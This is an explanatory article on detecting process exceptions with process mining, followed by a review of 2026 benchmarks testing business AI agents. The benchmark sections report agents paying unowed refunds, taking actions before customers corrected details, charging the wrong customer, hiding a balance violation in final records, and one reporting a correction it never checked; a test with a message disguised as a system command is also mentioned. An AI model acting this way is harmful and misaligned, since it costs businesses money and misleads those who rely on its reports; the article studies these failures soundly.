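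Kampik and Weske (2022), in *Event Log Generation*, surveyed 32 process-mining and business-intelligence staff at a large software vendor. Twenty-five disagreed that data quality problems typically don't affect the making of event logs, and four agreed. Of the 24 who said how many systems usually supply the data for one log, 18 said two or more. Eight people named CSV files, a common format for exporting spreadsheets, as a typical source. The survey was small, covered one vendor's employees, and measured opinions rather than the share of cases with missing steps, but it suggests that a log depends heavily on which systems and files someone thought to include. A log will probably leave out a spreadsheet that a clerk keeps on a personal drive to track disputed invoices.

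Dissegna and colleagues describe two standard approaches to filling such gaps, one that reasons from a process model and one that learns from data. Both will tend to fill a gap with whatever fits the usual pattern. That is sensible if a clerk did a routine step but forgot to log it, but if the clerk skipped the step, the repaired log no longer shows the exception.

Some events go missing because of how an analyst extracts the log. In an example from Bose and colleagues, a log that covers January to June lacks the beginnings of cases already under way in January and the ends of cases still open in June. Analysts often drop these incomplete cases, but this removes slow cases far more often than quick ones. If invoices arrive steadily and the log covers 180 days, dropping incomplete cases keeps about 96% of the invoices that take four days but only a third of those that take 90, which are quite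 likely to be disputed.

### Wrong times and wrong amounts

A log can also give the wrong time for an event. Bose and colleagues often found hospital data that recorded only the date of each event, which loses the order of events within a day. X-ray machines record times to the millisecond, but these can still be wrong because the machines store events before sending them and their clocks are out of sync. Fischer, Goel and colleagues also warn in *Enhancing Event Log Quality* that inaccurate times can put activities in the wrong order.

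A timestamp error of a few minutes can create a false violation. If a manager approves an invoice at 13:45 and the company pays it at 13:50, but the system records the approval at 13:59, the log shows the payment before the approval. Some of the early invoices in the purchase-order log could have a similar explanation, since an invoice can seem to come before the goods when a warehouse clerk enters the delivery a day late. Backdating is probably worse, because an approval entered after the payment but dated before it hides a real violation.

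Errors in content don't change the sequence of events. If a supplier bills $4,500 and a clerk enters $45,000, the invoice can still go through as ⟨R, M, A, P⟩, as long as whoever matches and approves it misses the mistake. A log that records amounts would contain the wrong figure, but an analyst could spot the error only by comparing the figure with another source, such as the purchase order. If the purchase order contains the same mistake, the error may go unnoticed until someone checks the bank statement. Such invoices count towards the 96% whose sequence is already familiar, so high coverage doesn't reduce the risk of these errors.

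Some errors show up only when someone compares cases. A supplier may send the same bill twice under two invoice numbers, for example, and the company may receive, match, approve and pay both. Each case on its own has a normal sequence, timing and amount.

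## How does process mining detect exceptions?

Process mining usually detects exceptions through conformance checking, which compares an event log with a process model or a set of rules. Rehse and colleagues list three main kinds of method: token replay, alignments and rule checking. Applying all three to the same invoice shows how they work and where their results differ.

The invoice has the trace ⟨R, A, P⟩. The small invoice company received, approved and paid it, but logged no match to a purchase order. Either nobody matched it, or a clerk matched it on paper without logging it. The company's model allows ⟨R, M, (Q, M)ᵏ, A, P⟩, which requires a match (M) before approval (A), so the trace deviates.

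### Token replay

Token replay resembles moving counters across a board. The model has a space in front of each step, and the step can take place only if a counter, or *token*, is in that space. The step consumes the token and produces a new one in the next space. The space after M leads to both A and Q, and whichever comes next takes the token. For ⟨R, A, P⟩, the replay goes like this:

1. The program puts a token in front of R.
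2. R consumes it and produces one in front of M.
3. The trace continues with A, but the space in front of A is empty. The program adds the missing token and makes a note of it. A consumes this token and produces one in front of P.
4. P consumes that token and produces a final one, which the program consumes to close the case.

The token in front of M is left over. In total, the replay produced four tokens (not counting the one the program had to add) and consumed four. One was missing and one remained. Van der Aalst and Carmona give the formula for *fitness*, the degree to which a trace agrees with the model:

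fitness = ½(1 − missing / consumed) + ½(1 − remaining / produced) = ½(1 − 1/4) + ½(1 − 1/4) = 0.75.

A trace that follows the model exactly scores 1.

### Alignments

An alignment pairs the trace with the most similar path through the model:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | R | – | A | P |
| Model | R | M | A | P |

A step that appears in both rows costs nothing. A step that appears in only one row costs 1, so this alignment costs 1. In the worst case nothing would pair up, and the cost would be the three steps of the trace plus the four steps of the model's shortest path, or 7. Fitness is 1 minus the actual cost divided by the worst possible cost:

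fitness = 1 − 1/7 = 6/7 ≈ 0.86.

Alignments name the missing step, M, which makes them easier to interpret than leftover tokens, but they don't quite match how auditors think. In *Auditors’ Categorization of Process Deviations* (2024), experienced auditors sorted 62 deviations into missing, duplicated and reordered activities. An alignment shows a missing activity as a gap in the top row and a duplicated one as a gap in the bottom row, but it has no single symbol for reordering. If the company approves an invoice before matching it, ⟨R, A, M, P⟩, two alignments tie for the fewest gaps, with two each. One shows the approval as too early and the other shows the match as too late, so the program has no basis for choosing between them.

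Alignments can also be slow to compute, because in the worst case the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the size of the model or the trace.

### Rules

Rule checking doesn't need a complete model. Declare is a language of rule templates that an analyst fills in with activity names. Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, use templates such as these:

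- *Precedence*(A, P): P occurs only if A has occurred earlier. In words, payment only after approval.
- *Response*(A, P): if A occurs, P occurs later. The company eventually pays every invoice it approves.
- *AtMost1*(P): the company pays an invoice at most once.
- *NotCoExistence*(x, y): x and y never occur in the same case.

The invoice ⟨R, A, P⟩ satisfies the rule "payment only after approval" but violates *Precedence*(M, A), which allows approval only after matching. A company that had written only the payment rule would not have found this invoice. Someone has to think of each rule first, although Norouzifar and colleagues save some of this work by using language models to turn experts' written descriptions of a process into Declare rules.

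A precedence rule is also useful while a case is still running. Software can check it at the moment someone tries to pay and can block the payment. A response rule is weaker in this respect, since an approved invoice that nobody has paid yet might still get paid tomorrow. (The same kinds of rule can check an agent's own trace, a separate subject.)

### Where the methods disagree

Here are the results for six invoices:

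| Invoice | Trace | Token replay | Alignment | Payment only after approval | Approval only after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never matched | ⟨R, A, P⟩ | 0.75 | 0.86 | satisfied | violated |
| Monthly rent | ⟨R, M, P⟩ | 0.75 | 0.86 | violated | satisfied |
| Price dispute, no approval | ⟨R, M, Q, M, P⟩ | 0.83 | 0.89 | violated | satisfied |
| New price after approval | ⟨R, M, A, Q, M, P⟩ | 0.86 | 0.80 | satisfied | satisfied |
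| Paid twice | ⟨R, M, A, P, P⟩ | 0.83 | 0.89 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Consulting work | ⟨R, M, A, P⟩ | 1 | 1 | satisfied | satisfied |

The two rules miss the invoice whose price changed after approval. The company approved one amount and paid another, but the rule requires only that an approval precede the payment. The two rules also miss the double payment, which *AtMost1*(P) would detect.

The scores don't measure how serious a deviation is. The dispute that ended in an unapproved payment is more serious than the rent, but it scores higher because one missing step lowers the score less in a longer trace. Token replay and alignments also rank the rent and the late price change in opposite orders. An analyst can give some deviations a higher weight than others, for example 10 for a missing approval and 1 for an extra query. But someone has to decide in advance how bad each deviation would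 be, as Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025) note in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*.

The consulting invoice, which should have gone to the procurement department, gets a perfect result everywhere.

Some methods check amounts and people as well as the order of steps. In an example from van der Aalst and Carmona, a bank offers €500 to a customer who applied for €200. The steps are in the right order, but the offer breaks a rule that it must not exceed the amount requested. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* (Jans and Hosseinpour, 2018) lists invented purchase orders, including one for 12,000 that has a signature, a release and a goods receipt, but an invoice for 120,052. A rule that compares the two amounts would catch this mismatch, which a check of the steps alone would miss.

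### Loose models and strict models

What a check flags depends on how much the model allows, and an analyst can describe that with three measures.

The *fitness* of a whole log is the extent to which the model allows the recorded behavior. The company's own model allows 960 of the month's 1,000 invoices, and the average alignment fitness is 0.99. An average can hide how many cases deviate, because most of those cases deviate only slightly. *Effects of the application of a checklist during trauma resuscitations*, a review of medical studies, describes a study in which emergency teams had a fitness of 0.80 against an ideal sequence of six tasks. Only 26.1% of the resuscitations followed the sequence completely. With a checklist, fitness rose to 0.91 and that share rose to 59.4%.

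*Exploring deviations between your process and the target process*, a page in the manual for Celonis' commercial software, describes another measure, a conformance rate defined as the percentage of *events* that conform. If each unapproved payment counts as one deviating event, the invoice company's rate is 99%, although it paid 4% of its invoices without approval.

*Precision* is the extent to which the behaviour that the model allows occurs in the log. A common way to measure it is to go through the log event by event. At each point, the method counts the activities that the model allows next and the activities that come next in at least one case in the log. It then divides the second total by the first. Counting variants wouldn't work for the company's model, because its loop allows infinitely many.

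*Generalization* is the extent to which the model accepts legitimate behaviour that hasn't occurred yet. It matters because, as the previous section showed, a log can lack most of the variants that a process can produce.

Here are four possible models of the company's process, with what each would do to the month's log and to two future invoices:

| Model | Past invoices flagged | Precision | Flags a third price query | Flags ⟨R, M, P⟩ |
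|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activity, in any order, any number of times | 0 | 0.30 | no | no |
| The company's own model | 40 | almost 1 | no | yes |
| Exactly the four variants in the log | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Only ⟨R, M, A, P⟩ | 150 | 1 | yes | yes |

The first model allows all five activities at every point, while the log contains an average of 1.5 of them at each point, so the model's precision is 1.5/5, or 0.30. The model has perfect fitness but cannot detect exceptions, because it would accept even a payment for an invoice that never arrived.

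The model with exactly four variants has perfect fitness and perfect precision, yet it isn't much better. It accepts every unapproved payment that looks like the rent, because the rent is in the log. But it flags a harmless third query when a supplier gets a price wrong three times, a weakness that generalization is meant to capture.

The strictest model flags 150 invoices, but none of them was a problem. Of these, 110 had a wrong price that the company resolved in the usual way, and the other 40 were for rent.

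*An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2020) describes these aims and a fourth, simplicity, as in tension. A small model accepts only a few of the recorded traces. Larger models accept more, and at the extreme a model has a separate path for each trace. No setting between these extremes separates harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, because none of the measures includes harm.

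### Filtering out rare behaviour, or looking for it

Many discovery algorithms, which derive a model from a log, filter out rare behaviour by default. According to Polyvyanyy and colleagues, most of them aim for models that can reproduce the frequent traces. Filtering keeps the model readable, as with the filtered logs described earlier. It also keeps the model precise, since accommodating a few odd cases can mean allowing many others that never occurred. For example, a model that accepts the rent payments has to let the process skip the approval. If it also allows price queries, it will probably accept a disputed invoice that nobody approved, although this has never happened.

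A typical filter drops any pair of successive activities that occurs less often than a set threshold. In the company's log, M is directly followed by P in 4% of cases. A threshold of 5% removes this pair, so the derived model treats every unapproved payment as a deviation. A threshold of 3% keeps the pair, so the model accepts them all. An analyst who leaves the threshold at its default may therefore be deciding, without knowing it, whether unapproved payments are flagged.

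Other methods deliberately search for rare patterns. *Discovering Infrequent Behavioral Patterns in Process Models* (Chapela-Campa, Mucientes and Lama) presents WoMine-i, an algorithm that searches for rare combinations of steps. In the paper's example, 100 students take a course; 44 skip an optional class and 40 pass the exam at the first attempt, but only five do both. Every step in this pattern is common on its own, and the step from the second chapter to the exam occurs in all 100 traces, so a filter that checks one step at a time would miss it.

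The algorithm starts with the smallest meaningful pieces of a process model and extends them with neighbouring pieces. After each extension, it counts the traces that run through the whole pattern. When the count falls below the threshold, it can generally stop extending that pattern, because any larger pattern containing it is at least as rare. This avoids checking every possible combination.

Such a search could find the worrying invoice ⟨R, M, Q, M, P⟩ if it were in the log. Price queries and missing approvals are both fairly common there, and only the combination would be rare. But the algorithm looks for patterns inside a process model, so it can't find unapproved payments that a filter has already removed from the model. It also finds rare patterns whether or not they indicate a problem. The five students who skipped the class and passed anyway, for example, may have been the best in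 the course.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues propose a measure that scores a model by how many bits a computer needs on average to encode a trace, where a trace of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. With the frequencies from the company's log, the invoice with two wrong prices takes about 10 bits, a rent payment 4.6 bits and the consulting invoice 0.2 bits. By this measure too, the invoice with two wrong prices is the most surprising of the three, although its double query was harmless, and the consulting invoice is the least surprising, although it is the only one that went wrong.

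### One fault, many cases

All of these methods analyze one case at a time. Some exceptions are visible only when cases are compared, such as a supplier's bill that arrives twice under two invoice numbers.

Stertz, Winter and Rinderle-Ma (2022), in *Discovering Instance Spanning Exceptions from Process Execution Logs*, give the example of a food factory where maintenance staff discover that a blade is missing from a machine. Someone must now search everything the factory has produced since the last maintenance. The trace of any one product shows at most a delay or an extra search. The paper draws on a collection of 114 real-world constraints that link several cases, about 14% of which deal with exceptions, and it sorts these into five types:

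| Type | Example | What the log must record, besides identifiers and activities |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | One plane has trouble landing and delays the planes behind it | times |
| Cancel | A garage runs several diagnoses on a car and stops the others when one finds the fault | whether a step finished or someone aborted it |
| Redo | One student misses a concept, so the teacher repeats it for the whole class | whether a finished step succeeded or failed |
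| Change | Bad weather diverts a cargo plane, and staff must bundle the cargo again | starts and reassignments |
| Rework | The lost blade | aborted steps |

The invoice company's log, with its three columns, would support only the search for "wait" exceptions, which are steps that take unusually long, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The method treats the first slow case as the trigger and the slow cases directly after it as the consequences. If the connection to the bank fails one morning and 60 payments go out a day late, the method should group them together. However, it would label the first late payment as the trigger, when that payment was only the first one affected by a failure in another system.

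Faults that cause no delay are even harder to detect. If somebody loads the wrong exchange rate and the company overpays 60 foreign suppliers, no step is late, aborted or repeated, so none of the five searches would find the error. An analyst would have to compare the amounts across invoices, or wait for someone to notice that the bank balance is too low.

### When orders, deliveries and invoices don't match one to one

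An ordinary event log assigns each event to exactly one case. Purchasing doesn't fit that format well, since one order can lead to several deliveries, one invoice can cover several orders, and one payment can settle several invoices. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (Calegari, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of distortion. The log may duplicate an event because it belongs to several cases (*convergence*), as with the payment run that became three payments, or mix up unrelated events because they belong to the same case (*divergence*).

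Divergence can hide a violation. Say a company orders chairs and desks on one order, and its rule is to pay only after the goods arrive. The following happens:

1. The chairs arrive.
2. The invoice for the desks arrives.
3. The company pays for the desks.
4. The desks arrive.

Treating a whole order as one case can hide a violation. A rule that goods must arrive before payment is met if any goods in the order arrived first, even if they weren't the goods being paid for. It can also flag a proper order. If the rule is that no invoice may come before its goods, an order with two staggered deliveries can appear to break it, because the first delivery's invoice comes before the second delivery's goods.

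An *object-centric* event log removes the need for a single case number. Each event can refer to any number of objects, such as an order, a delivery and two invoices, and each object has a type. In the OCEL 2.0 format, which Calegari and colleagues use, the log can also record how objects are related, such as which invoice belongs to which delivery. An analyst can then check the rule for each invoice and its own delivery, and see the early payment for the desks. The supplier's double bill would also appear, as two paid invoices linked to one delivery.

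This works only if the company's software recorded the links. The public purchase-order log lacks them for lines with several invoices and deliveries, and converting it to a new format wouldn't supply them. The format also doesn't date the links, so if a clerk moves an invoice from one order to another, the log can't show when that happened. Calegari and colleagues warn that the extra detail also makes the data more complicated and analysts dependent on specialised tools.

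Van der Aalst and Carmona report that auditors in practice still follow one type of document, such as an order or an invoice, and that any type they choose creates noise if the documents have many-to-many relationships.

### How many deviations are real problems?

Very few studies have measured what share of deviations matter. Laghmouch, Depaire and Jans (2024), in *Towards Full Population Testing in Auditing*, say that only about 5% matter to an auditor, but they take the figure from earlier work and don't test it. It is a rough indication from auditing, and the rate could be very different in a hospital or at a support desk. It could also differ between two companies that pay invoices, depending on how strict their models are. For the strictest of the four models above, the rate was 0 out of 150.

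If the figure is about right, a large company that finds 5,000 deviations would have 250 that matter and 4,750 that don't. Jans and Hosseinpour describe these "alarm floods" as a critical obstacle to continuous auditing. Auditors often respond by checking a sample, but a random sample of 50 would contain only two or three of the 250. Process mining appeals to auditors mainly because it examines every transaction, and sampling the alarms loses much of that benefit.

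Laghmouch and colleagues tested whether a machine-learning program could separate relevant deviations from irrelevant ones after an auditor had labelled a sample. They generated artificial logs in which 1%, 2% or 5% of deviations were relevant, and trained the program on samples of 100 to 1,000 labelled deviations. It needed roughly 400 to 600 labels to reach the point where 90% of the deviations it flagged were relevant (precision) and it flagged 90% of the relevant ones (recall). For the company with 5,000 deviations, the program would find 225 of the 250 relevant ones and raise 25 false alarms.

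Real deviations are probably harder to sort than the artificial ones in this test. The program received a list of the rules each case had broken, and the correct answers came from a looser version of the same rules. A real auditor's answer may depend on a contract or an email that isn't in the log. The results also barely changed when a quarter of the labels were wrong, which suggests the artificial cases were easy to tell apart.

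*Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* tested software that guides doctors through the treatment of severely injured patients. In 30 emergencies, the software influenced or contradicted 74 clinical actions. The researchers judged 16% of its recommendations inappropriate, such as immobilising the neck of a patient who didn't need it. The teams neither followed nor discussed 47% of the recommendations. They most often omitted a drug that may have been indicated in ten cases. The guideline was therefore sometimes wrong when doctors departed from it, but apparently less often than they ignored it. The study is small, and its rate of inappropriate recommendations can't be converted into a rate of harmless deviations.

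The public purchase-order log doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't record whether anyone at the company considered the early invoices a problem.

### Sensible deviations

One could object that looking for deviations is the wrong approach altogether, since experienced staff often depart from the procedure for good reasons. The interviews and literature that Grohs and colleagues draw on support the premise. Their framework sorts a deviation by asking, in order:

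1. Is the log wrong? A recorded logout without an earlier login is impossible, for example, so the deviation is a false alarm.
2. Is the model wrong or out of date? This is also a false alarm.
3. Is it a justified exception that the model leaves out for simplicity? A tax payment has no purchase order, so nobody can match it to one.
4. If none of these applies, is the effect on the process good, bad or neutral?
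5. Is it worth doing anything about?

A deviation can pass all five questions and be an improvement the company should adopt. Eight experienced practitioners tried the framework on invented deviations and mostly reached similar verdicts. The study didn't test whether those verdicts were right, and it reports no rate for any category.

A well-meant deviation can still do harm. The practitioners whom Grohs and colleagues interviewed while developing the framework pointed out that employees can't always foresee the consequences of a shortcut. For example, a clerk who skips the match to pay a small supplier on time may also let a duplicate bill through.

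Auditors test each explanation for an exception by turning it into a rule. Van der Aalst and Carmona give an example in which 16% of purchases have no goods receipt. The auditor suspects that these purchases were services, which are not delivered to a warehouse, and checks each one. The auditor then removes the services from the list of exceptions, leaving any goods without a receipt.

Changing the model is riskier. Making approval optional would allow the rent payments, but the model would also accept an unapproved payment of $600,000 for a machine. It would be safer to make approval optional only for suppliers with a standing agreement, but this requires a column showing which suppliers have one, and the company's log may not include it.

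The objection is therefore a stronger argument against treating every deviation as an error than against looking for deviations. Grohs and colleagues recommend that analysts filter out justified exceptions, which makes sense for finding misconduct. But a company about to hand its invoices to an agent should keep those exceptions in the analysis, because an agent that followed the written procedure exactly would hold up the office rent forty times a month and look for a purchase order for every tax payment.

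## Which steps of a business procedure do agents get wrong in tests?

In tests published in 2026, agents failed on ordinary steps as well as on exceptions. They left out notices that the procedure requires, didn't ask for facts that only the customer had, and made single wrong entries that spoiled the rest of a case. They also did clearly worse when the written rules didn't cover a request, which fits the common view that agents fail mainly on rare cases. But none of the tests sorts its cases by how often they occur in real work, so the evidence on that view is only indirect.

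In most of the tests, researchers build a copy of some business software and fill it with invented records. A second language model plays a customer, and the agent talks to this customer and uses tools to change the records. A program then checks the records and sometimes the conversation.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the conversation as well as the final records, because the records may not show that an agent skipped a required step. It gives the example of a customer who phones a bank to dispute a payment. Under Regulation E, a US rule, a bank that wants written confirmation of the dispute must say so when the customer reports it and give an address. An agent that left out this notice could still file the same dispute as an agent that gave it.

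The test, from October 2026, has 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare, telecommunications, utilities and government benefits. Seven models tried each task once. They reached the right result in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but also followed the required procedure in only 13.8%. The best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 21.7% of its runs, and GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, did both in 20.8%. The gap was larger in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the right result but only 5.7% also followed the procedure.

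The steps the agents skipped are part of the standard procedure for each type of request. One insurance rule, for example, requires the agent to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller is authorized to report a claim. Agents broke that rule in 47 of the 466 runs that reached the right result but violated the procedure.

Conformance checking would probably find only a minority of these violations. Fixed rules about step order, permissions and confirmed data, similar to the precedence rules described earlier, caught 137 of the 466 runs (29%). In the other 329, the only failed check was a language model's review of the conversation, which covered things like the content of a notice or promises the agent shouldn't have made. An event log with a row for "notice given" would not show that the notice lacked the address.

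A language model that grades conversations can be too strict, and in this test a run failed if the agent missed any point, however minor. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 83 of the 87 failures the grader reported. This is reassuring, but the researchers had used the same 120 runs to refine the grader.

Stronger models failed in a different way in another test from October 2026. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong et al., 2026) uses 50 long tasks from a large payments company's procedures, with the confidential details rewritten. The agent has to work with 789 documents, some out of date, and 601 business tools. Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0% of the tasks and GPT-6 Sol 61.3%. Claude Opus 5 broke a rule in only two of its 50 runs, but it didn't reach the customer's goal in any of the 18 runs it failed.

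The results of the two tests don't necessarily conflict. The payments test mainly checks approvals, monetary limits and prohibited changes, whereas the customer-service test also checks what the agent told the customer. The payments test also used newer models. Together, the results suggest that an agent can be careful with money and still leave out a sentence that the law requires, but nobody has run the same models on both tests.

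Some violations leave the final records looking correct. In one payments task, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent paid a $60 fee, which emptied the account, and then received a refund and posted an adjustment that brought the final balance to $28.66. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash let a balance fall below the required minimum and later restored it in four of its 150 runs.

Other violations show up only in the records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that checked out a $15.50 order twice. Its reply, the tools it used and the order it used them in were all fine. The mistake showed up in the customer's loyalty points, which totaled 310 instead of 155.

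### How small errors add up

An agent that completes each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, completes all *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 30-step task 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. The last column below uses 112 steps, the average number of tool calls in the reference solutions to the payments tasks.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 112 steps |
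|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 89% |

By this estimate, Claude Opus 5's 64% task completion rate corresponds to a success rate of about 99.6% per call, or one fatal error in 250 calls. To complete 95% of the tasks, it could make no more than one fatal error in about 2,200 calls.

Compounding can make rare cases look harder than they are, because many rare variants are longer. At the small invoice company, the routine invoice ⟨R, M, A, P⟩ has four steps and the one with two wrong prices has eight. If an agent got every step right 99% of the time, it would fail on 3.9% of the routine invoices and 7.7% of those with two wrong prices. The agent would be equally good at every step, but an analyst might conclude that it struggles with unusual invoices. Even so, in the month of 1,000 invoices, it would make about 41 mistakes, 34 of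 them on the 850 routine invoices.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports the widest gap between partial and complete success. In this test, agents operate 23 real business applications through a web browser. Each of the 106 tasks has a list of checkpoints, such as whether a bill exists with the right date. The models that tried all the tasks earned between 23% and 44% of the available credit, but none completed more than four tasks (3.8%). Newer models have since replaced these, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

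One of the near misses was a $10,350 expense claim. Claude Opus 4.6 dated the bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the mistake and opened the bill to correct it, but never checked that the correction had worked. It then recorded the payment and stated the correct date in its final report. The attempt received 80% of the credit but counted as a failure.

### Why steps are not independent

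Shi and colleagues use the same formula to explain the low completion rates, but another of their examples gives reason to doubt the formula's assumption. An agent had to set up a customer, Arcturus Digital, in an accounting program. It entered both the company's name and the contact's name, Elena Vasquez, and the program named the customer Elena Vasquez. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that customer. It saw the expected balance of $55,000 and treated the task as complete. The customer record was worth one point out of 33, but four later checks depended on it, so the mistake lost the agent ten points.

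When errors cluster like this, an agent completes more tasks than the formula predicts from its success rate per step. In the extreme case, where all 30 steps succeed or fail together, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 99% of tasks, not the 74% given by the formula. An agent can also notice and fix a mistake, so one wrong step doesn't have to ruin the task.

The success rate can also change during a task. Every model in Shi and colleagues' breakdown passed fewer checkpoints late in a task than early on. Agents may lose track of long tasks, or their early mistakes may make later steps impossible, or both. The formula is a good warning about long cases, but it can't predict the failure rate of a particular process.

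The average score fell from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on the longest, but the longest tasks also tend to involve more applications and more checkpoints, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline is due to length. The paper doesn't classify tasks as routine or rare, so the decline is evidence about long cases but not about exceptions.

### Facts that only the customer has

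Zhao and colleagues tested what makes the payments tasks hard. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 43.3% of them under normal conditions, 50.0% when it was given the documents that applied, and 70.0% when the opening request instead included everything the customer knew. So almost half of its failures disappeared when it no longer had to get the facts from the customer, many more than when it no longer had to find the right rules.

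*Context2Agent Bench*, from November 2026, varies how the customer behaves. In this test, an AI model uses a company's documents and chats to build a support agent that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. At two invented companies, an AI provider and an airline, these agents resolved 66% of tickets when the customer was straightforward and cooperative. They resolved less than half as many when the customer gave a wrong detail and corrected it in the next message.

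The agents often acted too early. They changed the ticket, disabled a security key or paid out money after the first message, and didn't reverse the action when the customer sent a correction. They also had trouble with customers who changed their goal or gave only the information the agent asked for. Each ticket had only one type of customer, so part of the difference between customer types may come from the tickets themselves.

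Roughly nine in ten agents also paid money the company didn't owe when customers politely asked for refunds or exceptions they didn't qualify for. However, none of the agents obeyed a message disguised as a system command to issue a $500 travel credit.

An analyst would have trouble using an event log to find customers who correct information they gave earlier. A customer who corrects a booking number may well leave the same trace as one who gives it correctly the first time, because a human clerk would have entered only the corrected number. Any record of the correction would be in the emails or call recordings.

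### Turning business rules into test cases

Another method starts from the rules and constructs a test for each one. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTEST*, present a program that does this for customer-service agents. It works as follows:

1. It collects rules from the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. A language model adds rules that a business of that type would normally have, such as that customers may change only their own bookings.
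2. It splits each rule into scenarios. Each scenario states the circumstances (*given*), the request (*when*) and what the agent must or must not do (*then*).
3. It finds or creates records that fit the circumstances, and sets up a simulated customer to make the request.
4. It varies the customer's behaviour, using a library of 67 strategies. For example, the customer may miss a condition by a narrow margin or state something false as if it were settled.
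5. It checks the agent's messages, tool calls and changes to the records against the expected behaviour.

An airline's cancellation rule shows the second step. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is for business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. This gives four scenarios in which the agent may cancel and two in which it must refuse. It must refuse when none of the first three conditions holds and the customer has either no insurance or insurance that doesn't cover the reason. Testing the refusals matters because a customer who misses one condition might still meet another.

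In October 2026 Quan and colleagues applied the method to airline, retail and telecom agents. It produced 551 scenarios, of which human reviewers judged 88% correct, and it could run 504 of them. With a straightforward customer, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in only six scenarios. After two more rounds with varied customers, the total was 89. The extra runs alone don't explain the increase, because the agent broke the rule in about 11% of the runs with varied customers and 1.2% of the others. Agents based on Qwen-3.8-Flash broke the rule in 121 scenarios. (These figures leave out a technical rule against sending a message and using a tool in the same turn, which the agents broke constantly.)

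The agent's most common mistake, in 43 of the 89 scenarios, was giving a tool an invalid or unsupported value. This could happen at almost any step of any case. Half of the 89 scenarios involved rules that neither the instructions nor the tool descriptions stated. In one example, Alice asks for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. A person would probably see the problem without a written rule. About 60% of the runs with a violation left no sign of it in the final records.

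The low failure rate with straightforward customers is compatible with the payments test, in which the best models failed on more than a third of the tasks, because each run here tests one rule, whereas a real case can involve dozens. If an agent has an independent 1.2% chance of breaking each of 30 rules, it completes only about 70% of cases without a violation. Other testing methods also found a few violations that this one missed, mostly in conversations where the customer wanted several things, such as a new booking and compensation.

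Tests built from written rules share the errors in those rules. For the consulting invoice, the program would have used the outdated procedure to build a test that requires no procurement review, and the agent would have passed.

### When the rules are silent or have changed

The best evidence for the common view comes from requests that the rules don't cover, which is close to what "exception" means. In one test, *Context2Agent Bench* kept 67 tickets the same but deleted decisive clauses from two of the company's rules. When the rules no longer gave an answer, the agent was supposed to leave the field alone or hand the ticket to a person. The success rate fell by a median of 15 percentage points, far more than when the researchers scattered complete rules over several pages.

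One deleted clause named the team responsible for audit log exports. Without it, agents from six of the seven builders failed every ticket requesting such an export. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note and told the customers they had done so. A clerk with the same documents might have made the same guess, but the test did not compare agents with people.

Changed rules caused smaller losses, and their size depended on how the agent stored its knowledge. Agents that searched the original documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on entirely new ones, because the old versions were still in those documents. Agents that worked from notes, which the builder rewrote after each change, scored 3 to 7 points lower. A changed rule can affect thousands of ordinary cases on the day it takes effect, so these losses aren't limited to rare cases.

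Even agents that held every rule they needed failed on four tickets in ten in the airline part of the test.

### Changes elsewhere in the system

Business software often reacts to one change by making others. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents take this into account, using a copy of ServiceNow, a common system for managing IT work. The copy contains more than 4,000 automatic rules and 55 larger workflows, none of which the agent can see.

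In the main example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. Both are within the employee's security clearance, and the system confirms each assignment. But the employee now has more than three items, so a hidden workflow lowers the clearance by one level. This triggers a second hidden workflow, which removes any equipment that now exceeds the clearance, but the agent has seen only success messages.

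In early 2026, four models were tested on 50 tasks averaging 13 steps. They reached the goal in 22 to 38% of attempts, but did so without breaking a constraint in only 2 to 8%. When the researchers showed them every database change after each action, the share of attempts that reached the goal without breaking a constraint rose to between 14% and 30%. Lack of information was therefore part of the problem, but most attempts still failed even with this information. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

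It is hard to say whether these are failures on exceptions. Assigning a laptop is routine, but exceeding a limit of three items may be an exception. In an event log with one case per laptop, the assignment would look normal, and the change to the employee's clearance would belong to another case or to none. The experts who wrote the tasks put a trap in each one, so the results don't include a failure rate for assignments that trigger nothing.

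### Ordinary cases or exceptions?

The tests divide their results in different ways:

| Test | Date | Best rate of complete success | What the results separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World of Workflows* | early 2026 | 8% (Claude Opus 4.5) | what the agent can see |
| *SaaS-Bench* | May 2026 | 3.8% (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4) | length, checkpoints, applications |
| *BizAgentBench* | October 2026 | 64.0% (Claude Opus 5) | information supplied at the start |
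| *CXBENCH* | October 2026 | 21.7% (GLM-5.1) | industry, type of rule |
| *Context2Agent Bench* | November 2026 | 66% with cooperative customers (GPT-5.6 Sol) | customer behaviour, state of the rules |
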